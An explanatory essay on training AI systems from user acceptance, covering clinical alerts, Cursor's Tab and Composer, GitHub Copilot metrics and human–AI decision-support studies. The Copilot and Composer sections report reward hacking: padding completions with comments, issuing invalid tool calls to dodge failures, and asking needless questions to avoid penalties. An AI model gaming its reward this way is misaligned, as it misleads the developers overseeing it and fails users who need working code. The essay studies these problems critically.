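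Penn Medicine's account says that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes the lead researcher, Brian Strom, as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, calls the delays clinically important. It also reports that almost all the studies found better prescribing, and that most of those that measured patient outcomes found a benefit, so the Pennsylvania result is an exception. The result is worrying because the researchers counted the alert as a success whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient urgently needed the drug.

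The acceptance rate alone can't show whether a more forceful alert is better for patients, because that also depends on how serious the harm is when the advice is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that an alert gives advice that would help 90 of 100 patients and harm the other 10. With a mild version, doctors follow it for 60 of the 90 and 2 of the 10, because they usually recognise the exceptions. With a forceful version, they follow it for 85 of the 90 and 9 of the 10. Acceptance rises from 62% to 94%, 25 more patients benefit, and seven more are harmed. The forceful version is clearly better if the harm to each patient is about as large as the benefit, but worse if the harm is five times as large, as it might be when a patient misses an urgent treatment. The two versions are equally good when the harm is about 3.6 times the benefit.

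Hospitals can reduce this risk by making it easy to refuse advice for a good reason. PRECISE lets clinicians keep their saline order but prompts them for a reason, and the last version of the NYU Langone flu alert gave nurses buttons for common reasons not to vaccinate yet. If a hospital reviews those reasons, it can learn which patients the advice does not suit and stop showing the alert for those patients. That would also raise the acceptance rate without pressing people to follow bad advice.

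## Coding assistants trained on accepted suggestions

The hospital teams needed weeks to test each version of an alert, but companies that make coding assistants can test a new version in hours because their users respond to so many suggestions. These assistants run in the programmer's code editor and show likely next code in grey. The programmer presses Tab to insert the code or keeps typing to dismiss it. Coding is one of the better settings for learning from acceptance, since programmers can read a suggestion before they accept it and run it right afterwards. But because they can't run it until they have accepted it, accepting it shows only that the code looked right to them.

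### How Cursor trains Tab

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has a model called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day in total. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains it on what users accept. Tab either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. If it shows one, the user accepts it or keeps typing, and the company converts that response into a reward. The company uses these rewards to train the model, releases the new version to users, and repeats the process. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

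In the simplest version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is above 0 only when *p* is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by showing nothing. More generally, if an acceptance earns *a* and a rejection costs *b*, the expected reward is *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*), which is positive when

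*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Only the ratio of the two rewards matters, so 3 and −1 would give the same 25% threshold. A company that wanted a 40% threshold could use 0.6 and −0.4. The simplest reward, 1 for an acceptance and 0 otherwise, has a threshold of zero, so a model trained on it would gain by making suggestions constantly. The threshold is a minimum for each suggestion, so the overall acceptance rate can be higher. If half of the displayed suggestions have a 30% chance of acceptance and half have 70%, users accept 50% overall.

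Tab never calculates *p* explicitly. Suppose it has made a certain kind of suggestion 100 times and users accepted 20. The rewards add up to 15 − 20 = −5, and training makes that kind of suggestion rarer. If users had accepted 30, the total would be 22.5 − 17.5 = +5, and training would make it more common. The adjustment after each suggestion follows the policy-gradient rule:

change in the model ∝ reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code)

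Here π is the probability that the model makes this suggestion for this code, and ∇ gives the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises that probability fastest. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way.

The rule works only with suggestions from the version of the model that the company is adjusting. Once the parameters change, the old responses apply only to the previous version, which is why Cursor releases new versions so quickly. The model must also choose its suggestions somewhat randomly because, like a bandit algorithm, it has to explore.

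GitHub Copilot, an older and widely used assistant, handled the problem differently in 2022. According to an outside analysis that Jackson and colleagues describe, a small separate model scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Such a filter can only hide suggestions, whereas Cursor's training also changes what Tab suggests. Cursor's approach is more powerful, but it gives the model more ways to raise acceptance without being more useful, so Cursor's real reward is more complicated than the one above. It also considers the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

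### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 30 of the 79 that the new one made in the same time, and reject 49 instead of 70. That is an improvement for anyone who finds unwanted suggestions distracting, but it is not evidence that Tab wrote better code or that users got more of it.

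GitHub has published similar figures for a Copilot model that suggests edits to existing code. It trained the model on scores from an AI grader, but chose which versions to release partly by their acceptance rates in A/B tests. The November 2025 release showed suggestions 24.5% less often, and its acceptance rate was 26.5% higher. If the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that developers accepted, they accepted about 4% fewer suggestions than before. The April 2025 release raised the acceptance rate by only 10% but showed 17.9% more suggestions, so on the same assumption developers accepted nearly 30% more. Ranking the two releases by acceptance rate therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by the number of suggestions accepted, although by November developers had told GitHub that the model suggested too much.

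A filter can also raise the acceptance rate while the assistant writes less of the code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests at JetBrains, which makes several popular code editors, of a filter that hid suggestions users seemed likely to reject. The acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of all code that came from the assistant fell by 10% to 14%. Those falls were not statistically significant, with between 157 and 278 users per language. But a larger test, with about 3,500 users, found a similar pattern with smaller changes. It used a model that decides whether to request a suggestion at all, which raised the acceptance rate by 2.7% and lowered the assistant's share of the code by 2.4%.

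### When a suggestion saves time

Whether fewer suggestions are better depends on how much time each one saves or wastes. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) worked this out for an early version of Copilot from August 2022. They used two weeks of records from 535 consenting programmers at Microsoft. Copilot showed the programmers 168,807 suggestions, and they accepted about one in five.

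In their model, a programmer who sees a suggestion first spends time checking it. If they accept it, they may spend more time editing it. If they reject it, they write the code themselves, as they would have done anyway. Showing the suggestion saves time only if the chance of acceptance is above

*P*\* = (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Suppose a programmer needs 40 seconds to write a piece of code, 10 seconds to edit it from the suggestion, and 6 seconds to check the suggestion. Then *P*\* is 6/(40 − 10), or 20%. If the programmer also has to wait 3 seconds for the suggestion to appear, *P*\* rises to 30%.

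By this formula, no single threshold suits every suggestion. Cursor's 25% would be right for a line that takes 4 seconds to write and 1 second to check, if it needs no editing. A function that takes 60 seconds to write and 6 seconds to check is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above 10%, so a fixed 25% threshold would hide many functions worth showing. Mozannar and colleagues could not apply the full formula either, because their best predictions of checking time explained only 13% of its variation. They predicted acceptance instead.

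Mozannar and colleagues used past data to estimate what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the suggestions that programmers were least likely to accept. It could have hidden 52.9% of all suggestions, and programmers would have rejected 91.3% of the hidden ones. The researchers calculate that the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect this estimate is too high. It is too high because their calculation removes too few accepted suggestions. The 8.7% of hidden suggestions that programmers would have accepted make up 4.6% of all suggestions, so acceptances would fall from 22.5 to 17.9 per 100 originally shown. Dividing by the 47.1 still shown gives an acceptance rate of 38%. That is still well above 22.5%, but programmers would lose a fifth of the suggestions they had accepted.

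### Why acceptance favours fragments

Mozannar and colleagues also considered an assistant that shows whichever of several candidate suggestions is most likely to be accepted. They suspected it would favour short suggestions, because the first line of a function is more likely to be right than the whole function.

Suppose a coding assistant can suggest either a single line or a whole function, and neither would need editing. The line would take the programmer 6 seconds to write and takes 1 second to check, and it has a 90% chance of being accepted. The function would take 60 seconds to write and takes 10 seconds to check, and it has a 50% chance. On average, the line saves 0.9 × 6 − 1 = 4.4 seconds and the function saves 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20 seconds. An assistant that picks the suggestion most likely to be accepted will show the line, even though the function saves more time on average.

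This comparison undervalues the line, because the assistant can suggest the next line once the programmer has accepted the first. Ten such lines would save 44 seconds, more than the function does. But if each suggestion also interrupts the programmer for 3 seconds, the ten lines save only 14 seconds and the function saves 17. Whether short suggestions save more time therefore depends on how long each interruption lasts, which the acceptance reward ignores. Under Tab's simplified reward, the ten lines earn 10 × (0.90 − 0.25) = 6.5 and the function earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25.

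To test their suspicion, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model on the Microsoft data to predict acceptance from a suggestion and the code before it. They then used the model to score every possible opening of the known solutions to 164 Python problems, from the first word or symbol to the complete code. Every opening came from a correct solution, so the ideal suggestion was usually the full solution. When the model was given only the problem description, the highest-scoring openings were of all lengths. When it was also given one or more lines of the solution, the highest-scoring opening ended within the first fifth of the code for more than 60 of the problems. For at least 40 problems, it was just the first word or symbol, which saves a programmer almost no work.

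No programmers took part in this test, and the prediction model had learned only from the suggestions Copilot selected to show, which may have been short already. The test is therefore suggestive evidence, rather than proof, that a live assistant would shorten its suggestions. GitHub later reported much the same problem from experience.

### From accepted code to kept code

GitHub designed the original Copilot to get the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company came to think this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions, and developers had complained of suggestions that didn't meet their needs. GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures too, including "accepted and retained characters", the amount of suggested code that stays in the file. If a programmer accepts 200 characters and deletes 150 of them, the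 suggestion still counts as a success in the acceptance rate, but only 50 characters count under the new measure.

After the change, GitHub reported 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. The new model also responded with 35% less delay. Faster suggestions are easier to accept, so part of both gains may come from speed, and GitHub did not separate the effect of speed from that of the model's other changes.

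Counting characters caused a new problem, or at least did not prevent one. An early version of the model learned to write overlong completions padded with comments, the explanatory notes in code that computers ignore. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It now also runs suggested code against tests, has another AI model judge its quality, and asks experts in particular programming languages to review it. These checks probably matter more than the choice between counting acceptances and counting characters, because they examine the code itself.

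Cursor uses a similar measure, the Keep Rate, for its coding agent, which can edit many files and run commands on its own. Heule and Katz define it in *Continually improving our agent harness* as the share of the agent's code still in the project after fixed periods. Keeping code is stronger evidence than accepting it, since the user has had time to find out whether it works. But code also stays in a project because nobody has looked at it again or work on the project has stopped.

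The result can also depend on how researchers measure it. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that developers changed code from Devin, an agent that works largely alone, sooner than human code. Only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference after allowing for the fact that lines in the same project often change together. Code from agents under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code however the researchers measured it. A company that compares two versions in a randomised A/B test avoids some of these difficulties but still has to decide how long to wait and what counts as a change.

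Acceptance also depends on the developer. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Two of the best predictors of acceptance were the developer's past acceptance ratio and the version of the editor. Accepted suggestions came more often from older versions, which tended to run older AI models, so developers did not reliably accept more suggestions from newer models. Cursor has found that junior developers accept more from Tab and senior developers accept more from agents. When a company pools everyone's responses, the people who accept most readily supply most of the positive rewards, whether or not they are the best judges of code.

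### Composer and its reward hacks

In 2026 Cursor trained Composer, the model behind its own coding agent, with the method it had used for Tab. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. The person giving instructions is harder to simulate than the computer, so Cursor also trains on real users' responses. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running standard tests to check that the model hasn't become worse.

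In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, which Cursor has since replaced, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply, and delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. As with Copilot, faster responses may explain part of the improvement in users' reactions.

Cursor also describes two ways Composer learned to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad outcomes.

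The second hack was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. An agent should ask when an instruction is unclear, but this reward always favoured asking more, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

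Both hacks follow from the scoring that makes Tab work. Tab gets 0 for showing nothing, so it learns to show nothing when a suggestion would probably lose points. If Composer had a 10% chance of satisfying the user on a task, an attempt would be worth 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average under Tab's simplified rewards, so any way of getting 0 would be better. Showing nothing is right for Tab, because the programmer can keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug gets nothing from a broken command, and often little from a needless question.

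### Would users notice?

Cursor accepts that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, but argues that it also makes hacks easier to find. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving." The company can then use each hack like a bug report to improve its training.

In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. Users who object this often would soon complain about an agent that kept issuing broken commands.

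But Composer's history supports the argument less than Cursor suggests. Engineers caught the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The reward, which was based on users' responses, had encouraged those questions. Jackson and colleagues also say their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, which it doesn't do in a reward hack.

Users can object only to what they see, and some have stopped checking the code that AI writes for them. Cursor data reported in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* show that the share of developers who let agents commit code (save it to the project's official history) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a single month. Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too soon for many faults to appear. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) describes a bug, a missing definition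 in AI-written code, that stayed in a project for over three weeks before the maintainer fixed it.

Security flaws are the most worrying errors that users would miss, because insecure code usually does what its user asked. For example, a function that opens whatever file a website visitor requests can be written with or without first checking that the file is in the public folder. Both versions work when the programmer tries them on an ordinary file, so nobody will send a dissatisfied reply. If users accept the shorter, unchecked version slightly more often because it is easier to read, training on acceptance will favour it.

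Baumann and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this concern. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code in a session, users kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% when they and the agent wrote the code together. An automated security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the agent-written sessions, 0.15 in the shared ones, and 0.12 where people wrote all the code. Judged by Keep Rate alone, the agent-written sessions would look more successful than the shared ones, despite having more vulnerabilities detected. The developers chose how to work, so differences between their projects may explain some of this pattern, and scanners raise false alarms. Baumann and colleagues say the higher Keep Rate could mean either that the code was closer to what users wanted or that users checked it less carefully.

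Other harms build up too slowly for anyone to blame a single suggestion. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. The researchers also estimate that these problems slowed later work. Projects were not assigned to Cursor at random, and they adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, before the training described here, so the results can't be used to measure that training's effects. But they do show that a tool can please its users for weeks before the harm becomes visible, and a reward that arrives within the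 hour cannot reflect that harm.

Heule and Katz describe a second measure at Cursor, in which a language model reads the user's replies to judge whether they are satisfied. An error message pasted into the chat counts as a failure, and moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of success. This should work well for crashes and obvious mistakes, but a user who hasn't noticed a security flaw also moves on, so the flawed code counts as a success. Chatbots that learn from thumbs-up ratings have the same weakness, and they usually have no tests that could catch the error.

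### Frequent acceptance and attention

Users have to read a coding assistant's suggestions to catch its mistakes. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how closely students read them. They built Clover, an assistant that suggests one line at a time and sometimes deliberately suggests a wrong one. For example, a student who needs to add 1 to a counter might see code that subtracts 1. Students who accepted the wrong line failed the check, and those who rejected it passed. The researchers did not tell students about these checks beforehand, which the university's ethics board had approved.

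The analysis covered 55 students on a programming course at Temple University, who had an hour to solve one problem. Students who more often accepted suggestions with the Tab key tended to fail more of the checks (ρ = 0.73, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the students identically). Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to fail fewer, though this correlation was weaker (ρ = −0.26). Frequent acceptance and failed checks were both only weakly correlated with the number of tests the finished program passed (ρ = −0.10 and −0.17, respectively).

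The correlation of 0.73 between how often students accept suggestions and how often they fail checks is partly built into the measures, so it doesn't show that pressing Tab a lot makes students careless. A student fails a check by accepting a deliberately wrong suggestion, so anyone who accepts more suggestions of every kind will fail more checks. If two students never read the suggestions, and one accepts 80% of them at random while the other accepts 20%, the first will fail about 80% of the checks and the second about 20%, although neither pays any attention. Clover's acceptance rate also includes the deliberately wrong suggestions, so each check a student fails by pressing Tab raises both the acceptance rate and the failure rate.

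Hutchison and colleagues did not vary how often students accepted suggestions. Weaker programmers and students in a hurry may accept more suggestions and also miss more errors. To test whether accepting more suggestions causes students to miss more errors, researchers could randomly assign some students to a version of the assistant in which the Tab key works only after a two-second delay, then compare how many wrong lines each group accepts.

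They would also need to compare how many good lines each group accepts, because students who accept less of everything would pass more checks without being any better at telling good lines from bad ones.

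## Decision support trained for accuracy instead of acceptance

Cursor records which suggestions users accept by pressing Tab, so it can reward its models for them, but it has no record of which suggestions were right. Researchers who know the right answers in advance can instead reward a system whenever the user decides correctly, whether or not the user followed its advice. A system trained this way gets no reward when people accept wrong advice, so it sometimes gets the most reward by giving no advice.

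Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, a Harvard-led team, tried this on choices between exercise plans in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (posted in 2024, published in a journal in 2026). Participants read about a fictitious person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who is obese, gets little exercise, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. One set is pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other is running, dancing and rope skipping. An exercise scientist on the team had chosen the sets so that one was clearly better, in this case the first, because it suits Daniel's wish for flexibility.

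For each question, the system could give no help, show a recommendation with an explanation, show the explanation alone, or offer a button that revealed both. The researchers wrote the AI's advice and made it wrong on a fixed share of questions. Wrong advice came with a true but unhelpful reason, such as that running would work the person as hard as they could manage.

### Learning from decisions already made

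The researchers wanted a policy, which is a rule for choosing the form of help in each situation. They described a situation, or state, by five facts:

- which of four concepts decided the question (intensity, goal, medical condition or safety)
- whether the AI's advice was right
- whether the participant scored high or low on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking
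- whether the participant had done well on earlier questions about the same concept
- whether the participant had done well on three opening questions without help

The first fact has four possible values and the others have two each, which makes 64 states. The reward combined two goals:

reward = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *d*

Here *p* is 1 if the participant answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if they later correctly answer a test question on the same concept without help. Setting λ to 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

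To collect data, the team gave 142 people 24 questions with varying help and nine test questions without any. The software chose the form of help largely at random. The researchers then applied Q-learning, which keeps a table with one value for each form of help in each state. After each recorded decision, it updates the value for the help that the person received:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

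In this formula, *s* is the state, *a* the form of help, *r* the reward and *s*′ the state at the next question. The learning rate α controls how far the value moves, and γ controls how much future rewards count. Suppose showing a recommendation in some state has a value of 0.60 in the table, α is 0.1 and γ is 0. The value rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64 if the next person in that state answers correctly, and falls to 0.54 if they answer wrongly. Once the values settle, the policy picks the form of help with the highest value in each state.

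For the accuracy policy, the team set both λ and γ to 0. The value of each type of help in a given state then settles near the average accuracy of people who received it in that state, which is what a contextual bandit would learn. The accuracy results therefore don't show that decision aids need full reinforcement learning, although the paper argues for it because help can affect later decisions. Only the learning policy, with λ at 1 and γ at 0.99, gave weight to later rewards.

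The table has 256 values (64 states times four forms of help). The 142 people made 3,408 decisions with varying help, or about 13 per value, so many of the policy's choices were based on little data.

Buçinca and colleagues trained their system on stored data, whereas Cursor's learns while people use it. They avoided live learning because it needs a lot of data and computing, and because the system would have to try out forms of help that might harm real decisions. Using stored data also let them inspect the policy before anyone used it. Unlike Cursor's method, Q-learning can use data that a different policy produced, including a random one.

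When the AI was right, the accuracy policy mostly showed the recommendation with its explanation, or the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually gave no help to people with high need for cognition, and either no help or the button to people with low need for cognition. The two groups were treated similarly in practice, because the low group had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the high group. The accuracy policies for the two groups did not differ significantly (p = .10), so personalisation probably contributed little to accuracy.

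### Two tests with new participants

The team then tested the policies on new people. In the first test, 316 participants answered 21 questions with help, and the AI was wrong on six of them (28.6%). In the second, 964 participants answered 15 questions with help, and the AI was wrong on four (26.7%). The table gives the percentage of correct decisions for people with high and low need for cognition.

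| Help | First test, high | First test, low | Second test, high | Second test, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75 | 70 | 75 | 77 |
| Policy for accuracy and learning | – | – | 72 | 73 |
| Learning policy | 66 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Random form of help | – | – | 68 | 68 |
| Always explanation alone | – | – | 69 | 70 |
| Always recommendation with explanation | 67 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| AI alone | 71.4 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 73.3 |

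The accuracy policy did significantly better than always showing a recommendation with an explanation in both tests and for both groups. In the second test, it also beat random help and explanations alone.

Teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI would alone, so the researchers also checked whether people with the accuracy policy beat both the AI alone and people alone. In the first test, people with high need for cognition scored 75%, compared with 59% for people alone and 71.4% for the AI (p = .006). In the second test, people with low need for cognition scored 77%, compared with 73.3% for the AI (p = .01). Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, wrote in its announcement that people and AI together outperformed both "in many cases", but only one of the two groups in each test significantly beat the AI.

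The results for learning were weaker. In the first test, people with low need for cognition scored 66% on the final unaided questions after using the learning policy and 56% after using the accuracy policy (p = .02). People with high need for cognition scored 61% after either policy. In the second test, the learning policy had no advantage in either group. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that participants had less chance to learn in that test because it had fewer questions with help. They also point out that researchers know of few forms of help that teach people anything, so the policy had few useful options.

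Explanations alone had a mixed effect on people with low need for cognition. In the second test, those who always got an explanation without a recommendation scored 66% on the final questions, compared with 58% for those who always got both (p = .04). But they also followed wrong advice more often (76% compared with 59%, p = .04). They evidently thought about the advice enough to learn from it, although researchers had tended to blame over-reliance on people not thinking about it. Perhaps they found the misleading reasons convincing. Some may also have read a favourable remark about one exercise as a recommendation.

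If the team had trained the system on reported trust, it might have learned to encourage overreliance. In the first test, among people with low need for cognition, those who reported more trust in the AI followed its wrong advice more often (*r* = .44).

### Predicting when advice will help

One of the five facts in the state was whether the AI's advice was right, which the researchers took from the answer key. This gave the accuracy policy an advantage that no real system would have. They acknowledge this and say they did it to keep the experiment simple. But in a choice between two options, if one is known to be wrong, the other must be right, so a system with this information could always recommend the right answer.

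An invented example, with figures close to those in the first test, shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI is right on 71.4% of questions, people follow 80% of its right advice and reject 40% of its wrong advice, and people without help choose correctly 59% of the time. If the system always shows its advice, people are right in 68.6% of cases. If it hides all the wrong advice and nothing else, they are right in 74.0%. If it has to guess which advice is wrong, and hides 70% of the wrong advice and 20% of the right advice, they are right in 69.4%. The gain over always showing advice then shrinks from 5.4 points to 0.8.

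The policy also did not need to make anyone better at telling right advice from wrong, because it removed much of the wrong advice before people saw it. This filtering is still useful, but a doctor who got used to it might be poorly prepared for the errors it missed.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, tackled the more realistic problem of predicting from the case itself whether advice will help. They define the value of information for a case as

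value = chance of error without the advice − chance of error with it

If people misjudge a certain kind of email 30% of the time alone and 20% of the time with advice, the value of showing the advice is 0.10. If advice raises their error rate from 15% to 22%, the value is −0.07 and the system should withhold the advice. When the system is limited in how often it may show advice, the best policy is to show it where the value is highest, and never where it is negative. Unlike the filters for coding assistants, which hid suggestions that users were likely to reject, this one hides advice that is likely to cause mistakes, even if people would readily accept it.

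A person can make a decision for the first time only once, either with or without advice. The researchers therefore used past decisions in which different people had judged the same cases, some with advice and some without. They trained models to predict each group's errors and subtracted one prediction from the other.

In the stored data on fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without advice and 76% with it. The policy raised accuracy to about 81% when it could show advice on 30% of emails. A simpler rule, which showed advice on the emails a model was least certain about, never did better than showing no advice. That rule finds hard cases, but advice on a hard case may be too poor to help. Advice was more useful for identifying objects in blurred photographs, where it raised accuracy from about 77% to 85%. The policy reached about 86% on that task.

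The team then ran two live studies with 545 people in total. Some participants decided when to see the advice, and the policy decided for the others. With photographs, participants were correct more often when the policy decided (80% compared with 77%, p = .025). With emails, there was no real difference (82% and 83%).

One possible reason is that people were less willing to follow advice they had not requested. In the email study, they followed 85% of the advice the policy showed them, and 96% when they had asked for advice on the same set of emails. If they had followed all the advice the policy showed, accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. But people who ask for help with an email are probably unsure about it, and unsure people follow advice more readily, so the study can't show that volunteering the advice made it less persuasive.

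### How silence affects the rest of the advice

If a system sometimes withholds advice, users may also respond differently to the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants answered before and after seeing the AI's response.

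All the AI's advice was sound. One group got advice on every question. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when it was likely to help, and on two of the eight questions it displayed "No advice available." Both groups got advice on the last two questions, where the researchers measured acceptance.

Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, acceptance on those last questions was 38.2% with constant advice and 53.3% with occasional silence. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%. The drop among everyone else could easily be chance, but the effect of silence differed significantly between the two groups (p = .016). Actual skill, measured by first answers, did not predict who responded well to silence.

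Among the self-rated experts, silence seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance more than it increased acceptance. When their first answer was wrong, those with constant advice accepted correction 56.7% of the time early in the session and 41.4% later. Those who experienced silence went from 60.6% to 67.2%. In an exploratory analysis, silence also improved final answers more for self-rated experts than for other participants (p = .036).

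Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Self-rated experts reported less effort when the AI was sometimes silent (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that reduced effort raised acceptance by only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points, so something else probably explains most of the difference. Participants also rated their effort after making their decisions.

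The software chose at random when to stay silent, so the researchers could separate the effect of silence from the effect of better advice. Acceptance rose among confident users even though the AI was no more selective about quality. A company that rewarded its system for acceptance could discover the same effect and use occasional silence to make its advice seem more considered. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it can't show whether those users would also have accepted more bad advice.

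### The explanations people like

So far, the reward has not included users' preferences. A system that ignores these entirely may annoy users, but following them may make it less helpful. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025; first published 2024) looked for a compromise in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks, and at each junction an AI suggested a turn and explained why. About 30% of suggestions were wrong. The researchers had taught participants to recognise wrong explanations by features such as a mention of the weather.

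In the first study, 30 people tried three kinds of explanation: a sentence, a picture with the relevant parts highlighted, and a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no questions leading to the suggestion). They liked sentences best and decision trees least. They also followed wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees took longer to read, but people made fewer mistakes in a row with them, perhaps because the diagram made it easier to see where the last decision went wrong. Sentences were the best choice overall, but individuals did not reliably do best with the kind they preferred.

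The researchers then built a system that keeps two sets of probabilities for each driver. In the first set, the probability of choosing a kind of explanation falls as the driver gives it more negative feedback. In the second, it falls as the driver makes more mistakes with it. The system mixes them as follows:

final probabilities = λ × preference probabilities + (1 − λ) × performance probabilities

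This λ is separate from the one in the exercise study. A neural network sets it at each junction by predicting which way the driver will turn. If the network predicts the best turn with 90% confidence, λ is 0.9 and the system mostly follows the driver's preferences. If it predicts a wrong turn with 90% confidence, λ is 0.1 and the system mostly picks the explanation that has worked best. Suppose the system would show a decision tree 10% of the time based only on the driver's preferences, and 60% of the time based only on the driver's record of mistakes. The driver would then see a tree 15% of the time when the network predicts the best turn (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60) and 55% of the time when it predicts a wrong one.

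In the second study, each of 60 people used the balanced system and one of four alternatives. People followed wrong advice less often with the balanced system than with one that only followed their preferences (p = .02), and they took fewer unnecessary steps (p = .04). Yet during the drive, they gave more positive feedback to the system that only followed their preferences (p = .02). Afterwards, they tended to say the balanced system had suited them better. A developer who trained on the feedback given during the drive would have chosen the system whose wrong advice people followed more often.

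The balanced system did not differ significantly from one that always used sentences, or from one that considered only mistakes. Silva and colleagues conclude that it is no worse than the best single kind of explanation, but the study was too small to establish that. If they split participants evenly, each comparison had only about 15 people. Considering only mistakes may work as well as the balanced system, and drivers did not seem to mind it.

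### Overstating the AI's confidence

A designer can also change the confidence figure shown with an AI's advice, rather than hiding the advice or changing its explanation. An AI is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people can do better when the figure is deliberately wrong. They trained a model on data from thousands of interactions to predict how people use advice, then used it to choose the displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers. Showing the AI as more confident than it was improved performance in experiments with hundreds of people on four tasks involving images, text and tables of data. Performance included both the accuracy of people's final answers and their confidence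 in them.

The likely reason is that people often give advice too little weight. Suppose the two options A and B are equally likely at the start. An AI recommends B with a well-calibrated 80% confidence, while a user favours A and is right 70% of the time when this sure. If the user's errors and the AI's are independent, B is right in

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

of such cases, so the user should switch. But suppose this user discounts the AI by counting only half of its confidence above 50%. The 80% then counts as 65%, which is below the user's own 70%, and the user stays with A. If the screen displays 95% instead, it counts as 72.5% and the user switches to the better answer.

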